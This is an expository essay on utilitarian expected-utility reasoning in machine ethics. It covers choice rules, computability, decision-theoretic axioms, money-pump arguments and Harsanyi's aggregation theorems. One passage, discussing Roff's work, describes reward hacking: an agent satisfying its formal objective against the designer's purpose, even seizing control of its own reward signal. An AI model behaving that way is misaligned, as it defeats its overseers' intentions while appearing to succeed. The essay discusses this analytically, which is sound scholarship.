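# Utilitarian expected-utility reasoning as the formal core of machine ethics, and where it can be computed

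## What it would mean to put utilitarian calculation at the core of a machine

Machine ethics is the study, by computer scientists and moral philosophers, of how to make machines choose in morally acceptable ways. One of its oldest proposals is to program a machine to do a utilitarian calculation and perform whichever act scores highest. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting each person equally. Welfare means how well a life goes for the one living it. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill developed the view in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. It is a form of consequentialism, the family of views that judge acts by their outcomes. The main rival family, deontology, judges acts by duties and rules.

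Utilitarianism appeals to engineers because "greatest total" is an instruction to maximise a number, which computers do well. Still, utilitarian machines are a minority. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 systems that researchers had built or at least described in some detail. It classed fifteen of the papers as deontological and nine as consequentialist, including the one behind Jeremy, a 2004 program.

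### The choice rule

To apply the view, a machine needs a list of the acts open to it, the possible outcomes of each act with their probabilities, and a number for how well each person fares in each outcome. The rule is then to choose the act a that maximises

Σᵢ Σₒ P(o | a) × uᵢ(o)

where i runs over the people concerned, o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given act a, and uᵢ(o) is person i's welfare in outcome o. One can work out each person's expected welfare and then add across people, or total the welfare in each outcome and then weight by probability. The result is the same.

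A rescue robot reaches a burning building with time for one trip. It can go to the east wing and certainly save the one person there, or go to the west wing, where it has a 50% chance of saving all three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. If each person who survives has a utility of 1 and each person who dies has a utility of 0, going east has an expected utility of 1. Going west has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so the robot goes west. It would go west whenever the chance of success there was better than one in three.

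Half the time, though, this robot saves no one, and a person it could certainly have saved dies. Someone who finds that unacceptable may prefer to compare acts by their worst outcomes, which sends the robot east. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, observes that this cautious rule and the expected-utility rule take about the same computing time but differ greatly in moral terms. Using ones and zeros as the values also involves moral decisions. If the robot counts years of remaining life instead, and the east wing holds a child with 70 years ahead while the west wing holds three people with ten years each, the scores become 70 for east and 15 for west.

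Working systems contain visible choices of this kind. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) tests a simulated rescue vehicle whose "utilitarian" version scores a situation by adding 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, then subtracting 100 for each person dead, as well as hazard exposure and time. Delivering someone who would otherwise have died is therefore worth 200 units of time. The designers chose these weights, which are not found in Bentham or Mill.

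*Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (Burton, Koenig and colleagues, 2017) points out that classic utilitarianism attaches no probabilities to outcomes; these are a later addition. A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the difference. Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, but the bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. Alice acted wrongly if actual consequences determine what is right, though nobody should blame her, but she acted rightly if expected consequences do. A machine has to choose before anyone knows the outcome, so in practice it can only use expected consequences.

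### Decision theory, game theory and utilitarianism

Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The concept comes from decision theory, which studies how a single agent should choose under risk. In that theory, a utility function is any function that gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. The numbers need not measure welfare. If the robot's owner cares only about its resale value, the utility function scores outcomes by how badly the robot is scorched. The robot then stays outside, and its choice is consistent with decision theory.

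Game theory deals with several agents, each with its own aims, where the best choice for one depends on what the others do. If a competing company sends in a second robot, and each company earns a fee for every person its robot carries out, then each robot's best door depends on which door the other picks. Two robots that each maximise their company's fees may not save as many people as two robots could.

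Utilitarianism adds a claim that appears in neither theory, that the number to maximise is the sum of everyone's welfare, weighted equally. In *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of his *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill complained that critics seldom acknowledged that the happiness in question is not the agent's own but "that of all concerned".

Writers on AI often confuse these theories. A perfect egoist can maximise expected utility, so doing so does not logically depend on utilitarianism. Burton and colleagues are therefore wrong to call utilitarianism the foundation of game-theoretic rationality, in which each agent maximises the expected value of its own preferences. They are more convincing when they say that computer scientists use summed utility as a measure of social welfare, often without considering other ways to think about social good. Moving from one agent's expected utility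 to a sum over everybody requires an argument, and the economist John Harsanyi supplied the best-known one.

### Well defined and computationally tractable

People who call utilitarianism mathematically tractable may mean that the theory is well defined, so that it assigns a definite answer to every case in its scope, or that a computer can find the answer in reasonable time. The usual standard for reasonable time is computational tractability, which requires the number of steps to grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem (for example, as n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ).

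Stenseke uses a salad bar to illustrate the gap between defining a best choice and finding it. A diner who wants the best combination of 30 ingredients, and who can't judge a mixture from its parts, has 1,073,741,823 salads to consider. At one salad per second, that takes about 34 years. A robot that can combine any of 30 actions into a plan faces the same number of options. A computer that checks a billion plans per second could search them all in about a second, but with 60 actions it would need more than 36 years. The theory is still well defined for this robot, and a best plan exists, but unless the values follow some pattern that an algorithm can exploit, finding that plan requires searching them all. Undecidable problems are worse than intractable ones because no algorithm can solve them, however long it runs.

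The calculation can also fail when the arithmetic is trivial. A machine may have only two acts to compare but no agreed figure for how one person's broken leg weighs against another person's lost job, and more computing power won't supply one.

Intractability concerns how fast the required computation grows as a problem gets larger, so small problems stay easy. Four possible actions, for example, give only 15 combinations. A designer who accepts a nearly best plan can also often find one quickly. Stenseke objects that someone must then decide how far from the best plan is morally acceptable, and that this may vary from case to case.

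### Criterion and decision procedure

An old objection to utilitarianism is that nobody has time to work out how an act will affect the general happiness before doing it. Mill replied that people have had ample time, "the whole past duration of the human species", to learn what helps and what harms, and that ordinary moral rules reflect what they learned. Bentham had also written that no one should expect to apply his calculus strictly before every moral judgement.

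Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, gave the reply in the form philosophers still use, distinguishing a criterion, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is the steps an agent follows in choosing. Objections about the difficulty of calculating apply to utilitarianism as a decision procedure but not as a criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares golf, where physics governs the flight of the ball but players needn't compute forces, and investment, where total return is the test of a good stock but buying an index fund may still be the best method. A utilitarian can even hold that calculating is wrong whenever the calculation itself would make things worse, as when a fire spreads because a robot is calculating instead of moving.

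A builder can therefore choose between two designs. The robot may do the utilitarian calculation when it reaches the burning building, or its designers may do it beforehand over thousands of simulated fires and give the robot whichever simple rule did best, perhaps "take the surest rescue first". Both designs are judged by the utilitarian criterion, but only the first puts utilitarian calculation at the core of the robot. Computer scientists similarly distinguish a problem from the algorithms that solve it. Stenseke warns that moral theories blur this distinction, because an account of what is good usually also serves as advice on what to do.

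### Choosing step by step

The choice rule covers one decision, but a robot makes thousands in a row. The standard model for such a sequence is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from each state to each other state after a given action, a reward for each such move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the best policy maximises the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only signals whose probabilities depend on the true state. For example, a robot that hears a cough in thick smoke has to maintain a probability for every place the person might be and act on those probabilities. Sometimes stopping to listen again has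 a higher expected value than moving.

An MDP is utilitarian only if its reward is the sum of everyone's welfare. The discount factor γ is then also a moral choice. With γ = 0.9, a life saved ten steps from now counts about 35% as much as a life saved now.

### Where the proposal came from

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, took up the idea in a short paper, "Ethical Machines" (1982). Good imagined an ultra-intelligent machine that would read what people have written about ethics and infer one or more consistent systems from it. He expected such a machine to favour a Bayesian utilitarianism, which maximises expected utility using probabilities that express degrees of belief and change with the evidence. His prediction gave programmers little they could implement.

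Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, came closer to a specification. He wrote that a consequentialist robot could have a way to describe the current situation, generate possible actions, predict the situation each action would bring about, and evaluate situations. He acknowledged that prediction is difficult, but he located the ethics in the evaluation, which he gave the general form Σ wᵢpᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight on person i and pᵢ is that person's pleasure, happiness or other good. The formula contains no probabilities because it scores a situation the robot has already predicted. Different weights give different moralities; an egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, an altruist gives himself 0, and a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off addresses the objection that an equally weighted total can be unjust.

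Gips also thought a robot might be able to act by working out at every moment which act would do the most good, though hardly any person could live that way. Yet he didn't endorse the utilitarian design. Consequentialism looked to him like the most "scientific" option at first glance, but he questioned how anyone could predict happiness in individuals in a way that is additive, or even comparable. He thought systems of moral rules were more promising.

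Later builders have often taken the opposite view. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, the roboticist Alan Winfield argued that consequentialist ethics is the practical choice because a robot can estimate consequences by simulating itself and its surroundings, whereas it is much harder to see how to build in duties or virtues. Such a simulation can forecast where a person will be in ten seconds and whether a falling beam will hit them. Gips's problem arises at a later step, when the robot needs a number for how much the injury matters to that person compared with some other harm to someone else. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) leaves this step to the user. It describes a utility function inspired by utilitarian ethics that optimises outcomes on measures the user supplies, without committing to a single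 moral theory.

### Roff's warning about reward

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that engineers who use reinforcement learning are already building utilitarians without having decided to. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more. Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). A utilitarian defines the good in terms of something non-moral, classically pleasure, and maximises it, much as a reinforcement learner maximises reward. Roff concludes that the learner is akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges each act by the pleasure it yields, and that the old objections to this form of utilitarianism should reappear as engineering faults.

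Roff's best example is reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in a way that satisfies the formal objective but defeats the designer's purpose. She compares this to Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that supplies the best possible feelings for life. A person should plug in if feelings are all that count, just as an agent should seize control of its own reward signal if reward is all that counts. She makes a similar argument about harmful side effects, that an agent told to maximise one thing has no reason to spare anything its objective leaves out.

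Reinforcement learning is less like utilitarianism than Roff suggests. An agent that maximises its own reward resembles Gips's egoist far more than his utilitarian. Roff illustrates how act utilitarianism goes wrong with a person who jumps a queue because it benefits that person more, but a utilitarian would have to count the delay to everybody behind. The example works only if utilitarianism is egoism, which she herself denies. She also doubts that utilitarianism's criterion of rightness can be kept separate from its decision procedure. Reinforcement learning is poor evidence for this doubt, since a trained policy may simply map situations to actions without calculating any consequences when it acts.

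A weaker version of the claim is defensible. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes that instilling ethics by attaching rewards to outcomes "tends to align naturally with a consequentialist account". Whoever writes the reward then decides what counts as good, perhaps without noticing, and the agent can maximise that reward perfectly without benefiting anyone.

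Roff attributes part of the trouble to vocabulary. She argues that the terms "utility function" and "value function" lend moral standing to what may be mere numbers. She also claims that "utility" has the same content in mathematics as in moral philosophy. The simulated rescue vehicle of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues is a counterexample to that claim, because its score falls with every unit of time, whether or not the delay makes anybody worse off.

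## How preferences under risk become a utility function

The ones and zeros for the rescue robot came from its designers. Decision theorists can instead derive such numbers from an agent's preferences, under conditions set out in a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern presented in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944. The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

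Which option has the highest expected utility depends on the gaps between the utilities of outcomes as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose staying dry without an umbrella has a utility of 10, staying dry with one has 5, and getting wet has 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the outcomes are in the same order, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. The gaps therefore have to mean something, and preferences between risky options give them a meaning.

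### The four axioms

Consider a patient with failing kidneys who prefers full health to life on dialysis, and life on dialysis to death.

Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, she prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them, so she can't regard dialysis and a risky transplant as incomparable.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences. If she prefers a transplant to dialysis, and dialysis to no treatment, she must prefer a transplant to no treatment.

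Continuity requires that some probability p makes her indifferent between dialysis for certain and a gamble with a chance p of full health and a chance 1 − p of death. Many people object that they would accept no risk of death for a gain as small as $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) answers that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, though a car might kill them on the way.

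Independence is the condition that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses a preference. Suppose the patient prefers the transplant to dialysis, and the hospital adds a coin toss. On heads she joins a drug trial whatever she chose, and on tails she gets her choice. She should still choose the transplant, because her choice doesn't affect her chance of joining the drug trial.

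### From indifference to a number

A patient's utility scale can run from 0 for death to 1 for full health. A doctor describes an operation that leads either to full health or to death, and varies the odds. The patient would choose the operation over dialysis at a 95% chance of success and refuse it at 40%. At 70% she is indifferent between the two. Dialysis therefore gets a utility of 0.7, the expected utility of the operation at those odds: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.

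The theorem shows that numbers found in this way also determine her preferences between all other lotteries. *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a short proof, which can be illustrated with two treatments. Treatment X leads to full health with probability 0.5, dialysis with probability 0.4 and death with probability 0.1. Since the patient is indifferent between dialysis and the 70:30 gamble, independence implies that replacing dialysis with the gamble makes X no better or worse for her. X then has only two final outcomes, full health with probability 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.78 and death with probability 0.22. Treatment Y, with a 10% chance of full health and a 90% chance of dialysis, reduces in the same way to a 0.73 chance of full health and a 0.27 chance of death. Between two gambles with only these outcomes, she prefers the one with the higher chance of full health, so she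 prefers X.

The figures 0.78 and 0.73 are the expected utilities of X and Y. Any lottery over finitely many outcomes reduces to a gamble between the best and the worst, whose chance of the best outcome is Σ qᵢuᵢ, where qᵢ is the probability of outcome i and uᵢ is its utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

This greatly reduces the work of specifying preferences for a machine. With ten outcomes, once the best and worst are known, the answers to eight questions like the doctor's determine every preference among the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes.

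### What one cannot infer from the numbers

The end points 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If death gets 20 and full health gets 30, dialysis gets 27, because it must stay 70% of the way from death to full health. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b. Celsius converts to Fahrenheit in the same way, by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32.

Only comparisons between gaps in utility survive a change of scale. The step from death to dialysis is 7/3 as large as the step from dialysis to full health on every permissible scale. The ratio of full health to dialysis is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, on the first scale but about 1.11 on the second, so it doesn't show how many times as good full health is. A utility of zero also doesn't mean that a life is worthless.

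These utilities also cannot be compared between people. A second patient may also be indifferent at 70%. One patient may love life and the other care little whether he lives or dies, but they give the doctor the same answer and so have the same utilities. The second patient's utilities would represent his preferences equally well if they were multiplied by 100, but his preferences would then dominate any sum of the two. A utilitarian who wants to maximise total utility must therefore get a common scale from somewhere else.

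Even for one person, the gaps between utilities may not measure welfare. A patient might think life on dialysis is half as good as full health, yet refuse an operation with a 60% chance of success because she hates to gamble with her life. Dialysis would then have a utility above 0.6 for her, though she values it at half. Economists call a utility function cardinal when the sizes of these gaps are meaningful. According to Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002), von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the cardinal nature of their function had any normative significance.

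### Savage's probabilities

A fire chief who wonders whether a staircase has collapsed has no figure like the doctor's success rate. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from preferences alone. He replaced lotteries with acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. For instance, going out without an umbrella assigns "wet" to rain and "dry" to no rain.

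We can find out which of two events an agent thinks is more likely by offering the same prize on either event and seeing which bet the agent prefers. A chief who would rather bet $100 on the east staircase collapsing than on the west one collapsing thinks the east collapse is more likely. Comparing a bet on the event with a lottery of many equally likely tickets gives the agent's probability as a number. If the chief is indifferent between winning the prize if the east staircase collapses and winning it if any of 20 tickets out of 100 is drawn, the chief's probability for the collapse is 0.2.

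Savage's axioms include counterparts of the earlier ones and some new ones. His version of independence is the sure-thing principle, under which the choice between two acts does not depend on states where both have the same outcome. He also required that changing the prize never alter which event the agent would rather bet on. Preferences that satisfy all his axioms determine a unique probability function and a utility function that is again fixed except for its zero and unit.

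Savage's approach requires the agent to have preferences between all assignments of outcomes to states, including absurd ones. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes objected that one of Savage's acts would have to bring about total bliss for everyone in every state, including those in which a meteor has wiped out humanity. The probabilities are also only degrees of belief, so a chief can satisfy every axiom and still be quite wrong about the staircase.

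### The Allais choices

Many people violate independence in an example that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, even though the axiom looks harmless in the abstract. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
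| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Offered L1 or L2, many people take the certain $2,400. Offered L3 or L4, many of the same people take L3, since they will probably win nothing anyway and the extra $100 seems worth a slightly bigger risk. No utility function fits both choices. If L2 has a higher expected utility than L1, then

u(2,400) > 0.01 u(0) + 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400),

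and subtracting 0.66 u(2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34 u(2,400) > 0.01 u(0) + 0.33 u(2,500). Preferring L3 to L4 gives exactly the opposite inequality. The two pairs of lotteries differ only in what tickets 35–100 pay, and within each pair those tickets pay the same whichever lottery one picks. Independence therefore forbids them to affect the choice.

One can conclude that people make a mistake here, but the philosopher John Broome suggested that the table describes the outcomes badly. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may be worse than getting nothing in a gamble that was always likely to fail, and if these are different outcomes, the contradiction disappears. This is plausible in some moral cases, since a rescue service that gave up a certain rescue and then saved nobody is open to blame in a way that a merely unlucky service is not. But any violation of any axiom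 can be explained away by redescribing the outcomes, so there must be some limit on which differences count.

Lara Buchak, another philosopher, changes the rule and leaves the outcomes as they are. In her theory, an outcome's weight depends partly on its rank among the option's possible outcomes, so an agent can give extra weight to the worst case. Her axioms are essentially Savage's, with a weaker condition in place of the sure-thing principle. A designer who thinks this kind of caution is reasonable for a machine therefore has a worked-out alternative to expected utility.

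### Options that do not compare

Completeness is harder to defend in ethics than in finance. An investor can presumably rank any two portfolios, but it is much less clear that anyone must be able to rank an outcome in which two more people learn to read against one in which two more people live to sixty. Jean-Paul Sartre, for example, described a man torn between staying with his ailing mother and joining the Free French.

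A small increase in pay can distinguish such a person from someone who is indifferent. Someone indifferent between a military career and the priesthood would choose the army as soon as it paid slightly more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), notes that in hard cases a slightly higher salary leaves the choice as unsettled as before.

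Defenders of completeness can reply that a person always ends up doing something. If preferring an option just means picking it, completeness is trivially true, but picking an option doesn't show that it is better. Others hold that there is always a fact about which option is better, though we may be unable to discover it. A machine could then assign probabilities to the possible answers, but this helps only if somebody can say how probable each answer is.

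Utility functions can still describe a machine whose preferences are incomplete. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that if an agent's preferences satisfy suitable axioms other than completeness, at least one utility function respects all the preferences the agent does have. Usually many functions do, and they give different rankings of the pairs that the agent cannot compare. One can use the whole set of functions to represent the agent, who then prefers one option to another if every function scores it higher and has no preference if the functions rank the two differently.

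Such a committee can choose in more than one way. Suppose one member ranks three policies A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule that permits any option at least one member ranks first, which allows A and C. Aumann's rule permits an option unless every member prefers the same alternative to it, so it also allows B. Both rules leave the machine with several permissible options, so its designers must let it pick at random, give it a further rule, or have it ask a person.

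### Losing money through a series of trades

The best-known practical argument for the axioms is that an agent who breaks them can lose money for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that because it has more prestige for only slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges her $20 for each exchange, so after three exchanges she has her original offer back and has lost $60.

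An academic who foresees these trades could refuse to start. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean tells the academic that she can pay a small fee now to keep her full professorship and receive no further offers. If she declines, he will offer her the associate post in exchange, and if she declines that too, he will offer the assistant post. She works backwards. At the last step she would take the assistant post over the full professorship, so at the step before she would take the associate post over the assistant one. Her first choice is therefore between the full professorship minus the fee and the associate post. She prefers the former, so she pays, although she could have kept the full professorship without paying by declining all three offers. Because the scheme works even on someone who foresees it, it is a strong argument against circular preferences.

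The argument is weaker for completeness. Suppose an agent has an apple and cannot compare an orange with either that apple or a slightly bruised one. She may swap the apple for the orange, then the orange for the bruised apple, and end up with something worse than she started with. But her preferences do not require her to make either swap.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses, although writers on AI risk had relied on such theorems for more than a decade. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid these losses through a simple policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. If it has given up the good apple, it refuses the bruised one. Gustafsson rejects such policies because they make a choice depend on options that are no longer available.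 He argues that the loss of the good apple is a sunk cost and that only the remaining options should matter.

A machine can easily keep a record of what it has turned down and use it to avoid the loss. Thornley therefore has the stronger argument about whether exploitation forces completeness, though Gustafsson's principle has some appeal as an account of rationality. One can object that an agent with such a memory will look from outside as if it had complete preferences, but its preferences need not have been complete when it started.

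Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how an AI system behaves. His objection concerns continuity. An agent violates continuity if it refuses even the smallest risk of some terrible outcome, as would a machine with an absolute prohibition. Such an agent would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of that outcome, and the same to remove a 0.01% risk. This may be strange, but it doesn't guarantee a loss, and Gustafsson also finds only something close to a money pump for violations of continuity.

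Bales also doubts that avoiding every possible exploitation is worthwhile. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every member's own preferences are transitive, yet companies survive. Swindlers mostly rely on false information, which the axioms don't protect against. Gustafsson can answer that he is concerned with what is rational, however rarely anyone meets such a dean. But the frequency of such exploitation matters a good deal to a designer with limited time.

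### Form without moral content

The theorem is about behaviour. As Hänni notes, an agent that satisfies the axioms need not have anything like a utility function inside it, or even a concept of utility. A machine that follows a fixed list of rules could satisfy the axioms.

Without limits on what may count as an outcome, the axioms exclude no behaviour. Bales imagines an agent who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. These apparently circular trades are consistent with the axioms if the agent values a banana most at noon, a carrot most at one o'clock and an apple most at two. Anyone who wants to criticise the agent has to explain why the time of day shouldn't matter so much, and the theorem doesn't provide that explanation.

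The axioms require neither selfishness nor decency. A parent who would rather die than let a child die can satisfy all of them. So can a nurse who wants the kidney patient to suffer as much harm as possible. If the nurse's utilities are 1 minus the patient's, death gets 1, dialysis 0.3 and full health 0. These preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent, and no series of trades could exploit the nurse.

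## Why add up individual utilities: Harsanyi's theorems and their critics

The malicious nurse satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory, so the axioms alone give no reason to add one person's utility to another's. The classical utilitarians gave little reason either. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that Bentham told readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies over all the people concerned, but never justified doing so. Harsanyi gave two arguments for adding utilities, the impartial-observer theorem (1953) and the aggregation theorem (1955), and neither assumes at the outset that utilities add up.

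### The aggregation theorem

The theorem concerns a fixed group of people and a social ranking, which orders lotteries by how good they are for the group as a whole. It assumes that each person's preferences and the social ranking satisfy the four axioms. It also assumes the Pareto condition, under which two lotteries rank equally if everyone is indifferent between them, and one ranks above the other if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

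Let u₁, …, uₙ be utility functions for the n people, and let U be a utility function for the social ranking. The theorem states that there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ and a constant b such that

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

The constant never affects a choice. Fleurbaey and Mongin note in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015) that the weights are unique only if nobody's utility function is a weighted combination of the others' plus a constant. If Ann and Bob have identical preferences, for example, the theorem fixes only the sum of their weights.

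*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs almost no mathematics. A medical version of it involves two people, Ann and Bob. For each of them, full health has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0. Being on dialysis has a utility of 0.7 for Ann, and losing a leg has a utility of 0.9 for Bob. On the social scale, the outcome with both in full health has a utility of 1 and the outcome with both dead has a utility of 0. The problem is to find x, the social utility of the outcome in which Ann is on dialysis and Bob has lost a leg.

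Compare two coin tosses. In the "together" toss, heads puts Ann on dialysis and costs Bob a leg, while tails kills them both. In the "apart" toss, heads puts Ann on dialysis and kills Bob, while tails kills Ann and costs Bob a leg. Ann has a 50% chance of dialysis and a 50% chance of death in either toss, and Bob has a 50% chance of losing a leg and a 50% chance of death. Both are indifferent, so by the Pareto condition the tosses rank equally. Because the social ranking follows expected utility,

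½x + ½ × 0 = ½y + ½z, and so x = y + z,

where y is the social utility of Ann on dialysis with Bob dead, and z is the social utility of Bob without a leg with Ann dead.

Ann is indifferent between dialysis and a gamble with a 70% chance of full health and a 30% chance of death. If Bob is dead either way, the Pareto condition makes dialysis for Ann as good as that gamble. So y = 0.7a, where a is the social utility of Ann in full health with Bob dead. Similarly, z = 0.9b, where b is the social utility of Bob in full health with Ann dead. Therefore x = 0.7a + 0.9b, a weighted sum of the two people's utilities. The addition comes from the rule for averaging over a coin toss. The Pareto condition lets us replace an outcome that affects both people with outcomes that affect them one at a time.

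This proof assumes that any fate for Ann can occur with any fate for Bob. Harsanyi relied on the same assumption but didn't state it until 1992. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, do not need it. Suppose that, for every person, the utilities of outcomes P and Q have the same sum as those of R and S. Then everyone is indifferent between a coin toss over P and Q and a coin toss over R and S. The Pareto condition requires the same equality for social utility, so social utility must be a combination of individual utilities.

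### What makes the weights equal

Nothing so far rules out a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, which would count Ann nine times as heavily as Bob. The weights also mean little by themselves, because we can multiply Bob's utilities by 100 and divide his weight by 100 without changing any ranking.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk obtain equal weights from a principle of impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of welfare, they are equally good. Suppose that Ann is at level v and Bob at level w, and that they then swap. Impartiality requires

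u_Ann(v) + u_Bob(w) = u_Ann(w) + u_Bob(v),

with the weights already built into the two functions. Rearranging gives u_Ann(v) − u_Ann(w) = u_Bob(v) − u_Bob(w), so a rise from w to v adds the same amount to the total whoever enjoys it. The principle makes sense only if we can tell when Ann and Bob are at the same level, which requires interpersonal comparison, and the theorem doesn't supply that.

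The economist Amartya Sen raised a related complaint, that the weights might change whenever people's utilities do. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answered it with a version of the theorem that covers every possible set of individual utility functions at once. He added the condition that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two. The weights then stay the same whatever people's utilities are. If swapping two people's utility functions must also leave the ranking unchanged, their weights must be equal.

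### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's earlier theorem starts from an observer who has an equal chance of becoming each member of society, and who will take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. It assumes that one policy is morally better than another if this observer would prefer it, and that the observer's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms. It also assumes what Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call the principle of acceptance, under which an observer certain to become Ann would rank lotteries as Ann does.

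To the observer, the outcome in which Ann is on dialysis and Bob has lost a leg is a lottery with a 50% chance of being Ann on dialysis and a 50% chance of being Bob without a leg. Suppose the observer gives death as either person a utility of 0, a healthy life as Ann 1, and a healthy life as Bob 0.8, perhaps because Bob is lonely. By acceptance, dialysis as Ann gets 0.7 and life without a leg as Bob gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The outcome's expected utility is the average of the two, 0.71. For n people, the moral value of any outcome is the average of their suitably rescaled utilities. With a fixed population, the outcome with the highest average also has the highest total.

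Acceptance fixes the proportions within Bob's life, but the figure of 0.8 is the observer's own judgement. Two observers who accept every premise can therefore disagree about whom to help. Harsanyi thought that we can learn less about the nature of morality from the aggregation theorem, but that it rests on much weaker philosophical assumptions, which he called "almost trivial".

### Does the theorem add up welfare?

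The utilities in both theorems describe preferences between lotteries, whereas utilitarians add up welfare. In a passage that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote, Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only linearity.

The difference can change a decision. Suppose that Ann and Bob, like the patient who hates to gamble with her life, think dialysis is half as good as full health but give it a utility of 0.7. A hospital can put both on dialysis, or cure one and let the other die. With equal weights, total utility is 1.4 if both get dialysis and 1 if one is cured, so Harsanyi's sum favours dialysis. Total welfare is 1 either way, so a utilitarian who adds welfare is indifferent.

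The economist John Weymark also argued that even the linearity depends on how we choose to represent preferences. We could represent each patient's preferences by the square of the usual utility. Dialysis would then get 0.49 instead of 0.7, and the order of the outcomes would stay the same. But to recover the same social ranking of outcomes, we would have to add the square roots of the new numbers. We get a plain sum only because we chose functions whose expected values represent preferences between lotteries. That choice is convenient, but it has no obvious connection with how well anyone's life goes.

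Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept that Harsanyi needs an extra premise, that utility is a linear function of welfare. This holds if it is best to be neutral about risks to one's own welfare, so that a 50% chance of doubling one's welfare exactly makes up for a 50% chance of losing it all. Broome calls this premise Bernoulli's hypothesis and finds it implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Harsanyi's premises and impartiality together imply that everyone's utility depends on welfare in the same way, so one attitude to risk must be right for everybody. They argue that neutrality stands out for its symmetry, though that is a weak reason to prefer it. They have a stronger case that, under Harsanyi's premises, the right degree of caution about risks to one person's welfare is also the right degree of aversion to inequality between people.

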